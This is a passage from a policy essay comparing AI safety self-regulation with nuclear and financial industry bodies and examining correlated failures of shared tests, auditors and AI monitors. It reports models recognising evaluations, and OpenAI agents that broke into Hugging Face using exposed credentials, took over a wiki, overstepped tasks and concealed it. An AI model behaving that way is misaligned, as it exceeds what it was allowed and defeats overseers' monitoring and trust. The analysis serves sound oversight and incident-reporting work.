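American nuclear plants ran better in the following decades, producing about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they shut down less often and for less time. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every plant joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to a later change, in which many states deregulated electricity and a few companies bought up reactors. Steady output is also only an indirect sign of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel that inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had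 eaten away the metal until only a thin steel lining remained.

The nuclear companies also had less reason than AI developers to cheat one another. In INPO's early years, most of them were local monopolies whose customers couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier that spent less on safety, and they could often recover their costs through regulated prices. They could share what they knew without helping a competitor, whereas an inspector from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn something worth billions.

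### Brokers and their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority, operates in a much more competitive industry. It writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel any that break the rules. US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

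The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why the supervision matters. In 1994, two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found from public prices that dealers in many heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and reported in 1996 that the association had failed to police its members properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement.

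FINRA's more recent record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found a job with another firm in the industry within a year.

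These results can't show whether brokers would behave worse without FINRA, though they probably would. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. A Standards Authority that published AI companies' incidents and broken promises in a common form would let outsiders check its work in the same way. But self-regulation in finance left a good deal of misconduct, even with compulsory membership, fines and a government supervisor.

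### How AI companies have treated earlier promises

In 2023, frontier developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

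A company can protect its weights well without publishing how, so those zeros don't prove neglect, only that the public couldn't tell how well the weights were protected. The Seoul commitments are a better test because anyone can see whether a company has published the framework it promised. In December 2025, there were twelve frameworks and twenty signatories. That is far better than nothing, but publishing a document is one of the easiest things a company can promise.

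Companies have also tended to rewrite inconvenient promises before they had to keep them. Four leading developers did this with their commitments to pause, for example, and xAI did it with its cyber thresholds. None of these companies needed anyone else's agreement to make these changes. A common standard would not prevent this if each signatory could interpret or amend its own obligations.

### The accord and the planned authority

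The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority lack most of the features that helped INPO and FINRA.

| | Who checks | What a bad result costs | Can a company stay out? | Government agency behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Little | Yes, by leaving the trade association | None for the codes |
| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and possibly action by the regulator | Not in practice | NRC |
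| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Rarely | SEC |
| White House accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | No stated penalty | Yes | None with a stated power to enforce it |
| Planned Standards Authority | Certified auditors, and possibly its own testers | Undecided | Probably | None planned |

The accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring outside auditors from the start. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The auditors may find problems and report them to the board, which answers to the company's own shareholders. Signatories don't have to share their results with one another, so the accord also lacks the comparison between chief executives that embarrassed the owners of bad nuclear plants.

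According to Stan, the plans for the Standards Authority leave its enforcement powers undecided. Its founders could give it some without a new law. Members could sign contracts that let it publish their failed audits, fine them, or keep money they had deposited. They could also insure one another, as nuclear companies do, which would give each a financial reason to insist that the others be careful. Such contracts would have to satisfy antitrust law, and a member facing a large enough penalty could still leave.

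Membership is a more serious weakness. Under the current plan, the first round will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. In the two-company example, one company could then collect 2 while the other paid. If attackers moved to the least protected model, the members' safeguards might achieve almost nothing. 李 relates that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' earlier safety body, told reporters that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations. The person doubted that another would necessarily solve the problem.

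Companies have continued to make promises since September. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. More signatures on general principles do little about the prisoner's dilemma without inspections or penalties.

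Governments already enforce some common duties. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A fine might matter to a company's reputation, but a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than an hour. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, or $300 million for the same company. A fine that large could outweigh the gain from skipping many safeguards, though perhaps not the gain from winning a race that the company believes will decide the industry's future.

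For that reason, some developers now want governments to be able to stop them. According to Anthropic's framework, the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would let the American government block the release, internal use or even training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is still too weak. An official could wrongly block a safe model, as the NRC could wrongly close a plant. But a company would lose less by being careful if it expected its competitors to be treated the same way.

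Evidence from other industries suggests that a voluntary standard could hold for practices that companies would mostly want anyway, such as reporting incidents in a common format, protecting their own systems and agreeing on who to call in an emergency. It could also hold where each company only needs proof that the others are doing their part. It probably would not hold for a long pause or for security that costs a large share of revenue, unless companies would lose more by leaving the standard than by staying in.

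## Could shared practices make every company fail in the same way?

When companies all follow the same standard, they all adopt its mistakes. This can lead to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a weakness. For example, a hospital with two backup generators in the same basement can lose both in one flood. France's nuclear reactors show the benefits and risks of uniformity on a much larger scale.

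### Fifty-six similar reactors

EDF runs all 56 of France's nuclear reactors, which supply about 70% of the country's electricity. It built 58 similar reactors in a few successive series, the last of which was running by 2002, according to Rothwell (2024), in *Can the European nuclear power industry compete with the Chinese nuclear power industry?* Westinghouse, the American company that had licensed its design to the French, also built 58 reactors in the United States, but most of them shared a design with at most one other.

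Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, compared French and American reactors and estimated that the second reactor of a model cost 12.4% less to build than the first if the same firm managed both. Experience with other models tended to slow construction. So did building many models at once, perhaps because the regulator had to assess each one separately. According to *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, French reactors also ran better because of their standard design and because many sites had several reactors.

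In late 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found cracks in pipes that carry emergency cooling water. The cause was stress corrosion, which can crack metal under strain. This was unexpected because engineers considered the type of stainless steel used in the pipes resistant to it. EDF then found similar cracks in the other three reactors of the same series and in Penly 1, a reactor from an earlier series.

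According to ASN, then France's nuclear regulator, EDF shut down about fifteen reactors for checks or extended their outages. NEI Magazine (2022) reported that 12 were offline for this reason on 19 May 2022. By late summer, 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline for corrosion checks or ordinary maintenance, according to SpaceWar (2022). EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* gives the year's nuclear output as 279 terawatt-hours, down 23% from 2021. Corrosion explains only part of that fall, because EDF was also overhauling its reactors and catching up on maintenance delayed by the pandemic.

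EDF's inspection method had the same weakness everywhere it was used. The regulator, ASN, explained in *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* that the method was poor at detecting stress corrosion cracking and may have led inspectors to dismiss signs of it as spurious. Inspectors had already dismissed such signs at two other reactors, so EDF shut those down and checked them again.

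The damage would probably have been worse in a completely uniform fleet. EDF found that 16 reactors were vulnerable and that the other 40 had little or no problem. The main causes were the layout of the pipes and the stresses on them, which varied between series. But uniformity within a series helped EDF respond. Once it found a crack in one reactor, it knew where to look in the others, and it could plan to replace the same pipes across a whole series.

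The cracks caused no accident, but they threatened the electricity supply. ASN had warned in 2013 that France needed enough spare capacity to cope with a fault common to many reactors. Its successor, ASNR, repeated the warning in its report for 2025.

### Experimenting before standardising

David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, compared how far the French and American nuclear industries had standardised. They described a trade-off in which an industry that builds many reactor designs can compare them, but gets less practice at building each than if it had kept to one. They argued that the American industry's lack of standardisation had greatly increased its construction costs.

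In *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, Rothwell (2001) applied this trade-off to China, which was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers, partly because of how it had to finance them. He thought buying different designs could be a sensible experiment if China later standardised on one, but that China would need a programme to learn from the differences and might have to run the plants for a while before choosing.

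China's reactors did become more uniform, though slowly. By Rothwell's figures for mid-2024, China was operating 57 reactors of 13 designs, while 20 of the 29 under construction were of two designs. It had planned to standardise on an earlier design and built 18 reactors of that type, but dropped that plan after reviewing the 2011 Fukushima accident.

For AI, the trade-off is a reason to compare developers' different tests before making one of them the standard.

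### Five companies with a 10% risk

Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the companies share every weakness, either all of them fail or none do, so both chances are 10%.

| How the risks are related | At least one fails | All five fail |
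|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mostly independent, but with a 2% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five fail | 36% | 2% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

Each company's total risk is 10% in every row, so the average number of failures among the five is always 0.5. But even a small chance of a shared flaw makes it about 2,000 times as likely that all five fail.

If one company's failure is enough for a catastrophe, having different safety practices across companies gives no protection on its own. In this example it makes a catastrophe more likely, because separate weaknesses create more chances for at least one company to fail. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, and a spy agency may need to steal only one company's weights.

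A standard can also change each company's 10% risk, which may matter more than the correlation. If a good standard cut each company's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one failure would be below 10% even if the failures were independent. A bad standard could just as easily raise each company's risk. Whether companies should be made alike therefore depends on which practices they would share.

Diversity helps if other companies can detect, repair or replace what has failed. France could cover the loss of one reactor with others or with imported electricity, but the loss of a dozen at once was much harder to cover. Similarly, a hospital that depends on one developer's model could switch to another's if the first had to be withdrawn for safety reasons, but not if the other models had the same flaw.

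Frontier developers could probably gain most from diversity in how they detect dangerous models. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If each company uses a different test, each model is still tested only once, so there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through. If every company instead runs two independent tests, and holds back its model when either finds a danger, each company's chance of missing the danger falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one model gets through falls to about 5%.

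Variety therefore helps more within each company's assessment than between companies. All five could use the same pair of tests, as long as the two tests had different weaknesses. The main drawback would be more false alarms. If each test independently flagged 10% of safe models by mistake, the pair would flag 19%.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Tests that look different may still miss the same things. Software engineers learned this when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to improve reliability. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs can fail together. Teams may misread the same specification or struggle with the same difficult cases.

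AI models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. In a larger set, with more options for most questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

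Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found much the same with a different measure. If the trend has continued, today's best models may be less useful for checking one another than one would expect of models from different companies.

These percentages don't measure how often safety tests fail together. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people working separately would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. If an answer key contains a mistake, models that give the right answer will also appear to share an error. But the similarity does affect the common practice of having one AI model judge another's work. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because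 a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks it as correct.

Using a different model for a second check helps. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), when at least one of two copies of the same model failed a task, both failed 90% of the time. Pairing two different models reduced this overlap, but getting them from different companies brought no clear further benefit. One of the alternative models was also weaker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a less capable one.

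*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses research showing that combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as if the models had failed independently. Developers train on overlapping public data, evaluate their models with the same tests, and sometimes build on the same models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty evidence. Five models that read the same incomplete log of an agent's actions may all conclude that the agent behaved well.

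The same problem could arise with auditors. The six signatories of the White House accord have to hire outside auditors, and if all six chose the same firm, any gap in its method would affect all six companies. They could reduce that risk by using different firms or by having a second firm repeat a sample of the work. But using different firms would help less if a certification scheme made them all follow the same detailed procedure.

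A further reason not to rely on a single shared test is that models might recognise it and behave better during it, which would give every developer that used it the same false reassurance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), models can often tell when they are being tested, and larger models are better at it. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures this ability in frontier models.

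It isn't clear how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Recognising a test and acting on that recognition seem to be separate abilities. A standard could still reduce the risk by fixing the question companies must answer, such as how much help a model gives a novice, while varying the scenarios. Companies could also combine behavioural tests with methods that examine a model's internal activity, since the two are less likely to miss the same problems.

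### How one company's failure can warn the rest

Sharing incident reports can make a common weakness less dangerous. Suppose five companies have the same flaw in their monitoring, and each has an independent 10% chance every month of an incident that reveals it. If each company fixes the flaw only after its own incident, there will eventually be five incidents. If the first incidents are reported at once and every company fixes the flaw before the next month, there will be about 1.2 incidents on average (the 0.5 expected in a month, divided by the 0.41 probability of at least one).

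Reports can help this much only if the first failure isn't a catastrophe and the other companies can fix the problem quickly. They may also need to adapt the remedy, as English hospitals found when they copied Michigan's precautions against infections.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 gave other developers much to learn from. On 20 and 21 July, it published two reports that *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* calls "unusually candid". One covered an internal model that had misbehaved while working on long tasks, and the other covered the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

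OpenAI's technical report includes lessons that other companies could use. OpenAI's agents had used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials, so any developer could check whether its own are exposed. OpenAI also concluded that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent of one another. Otherwise, an agent that gets past one may disable the rest.

OpenAI did not disclose every incident. In September, researchers reported that its agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but had not disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", the company explained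 in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*.

But a similar incident can be worth reporting because the similarity may show that a weakness is common or that an earlier fix didn't work. EDF learned more from finding the same cracks in a second reactor than it could have from the first alone. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, and Calcalistech quotes it as saying its disclosure practices "need to expand".

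Current laws leave much of this to the companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to report only critical incidents. The law counts a loss of control as critical if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Thousands of unwanted posts on a wiki probably wouldn't qualify. Reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. That may help lawmakers, but it would reach the other four companies in the example above far too late. The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make.

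Public catalogues fill part of the gap. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, which draws on news coverage and so can't include incidents that journalists haven't found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and one for what it did to conceal this. 25 cases involved both. The scales can be applied to any company's agents, however the company tests them.

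A common report could build on this with a few more details:

| What the company reports | How another company could use it |
|---|---|
| The agent's task, tools and access | Check whether its own agents have the same access |
| How far the agent overstepped and what it concealed | Compare the incident with its own |
| Which tests and monitors missed the problem, and which caught it | Check whether it relies on the ones that failed |
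| How long the problem went unnoticed | Look for similar activity over the same period |
| What the company changed, and whether the problem returned | Decide whether to try the same remedy |

Companies could all use this format and still choose different tests, which would make their reports more informative. Suppose one developer's monitor reads a model's written reasoning and another's inspects the model's internal activity. If the first kind repeatedly misses problems that the second catches, every developer that uses only the first has a reason to add the second. If all of them used the same monitor, they might not discover what it missed until someone outside the companies was harmed.

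Incident counts would still be a poor way to rank companies, because a developer that monitors more of its agents' work will find more problems. Companies should therefore also report how many runs they monitored. Sensitive details would also need some protection, since a description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers or a competitor. INPO's members could share such details more easily because few of them competed. AI developers could first send the technical details to one another's security teams and a government institute, then publish them once the flaw is fixed, as software companies often do.
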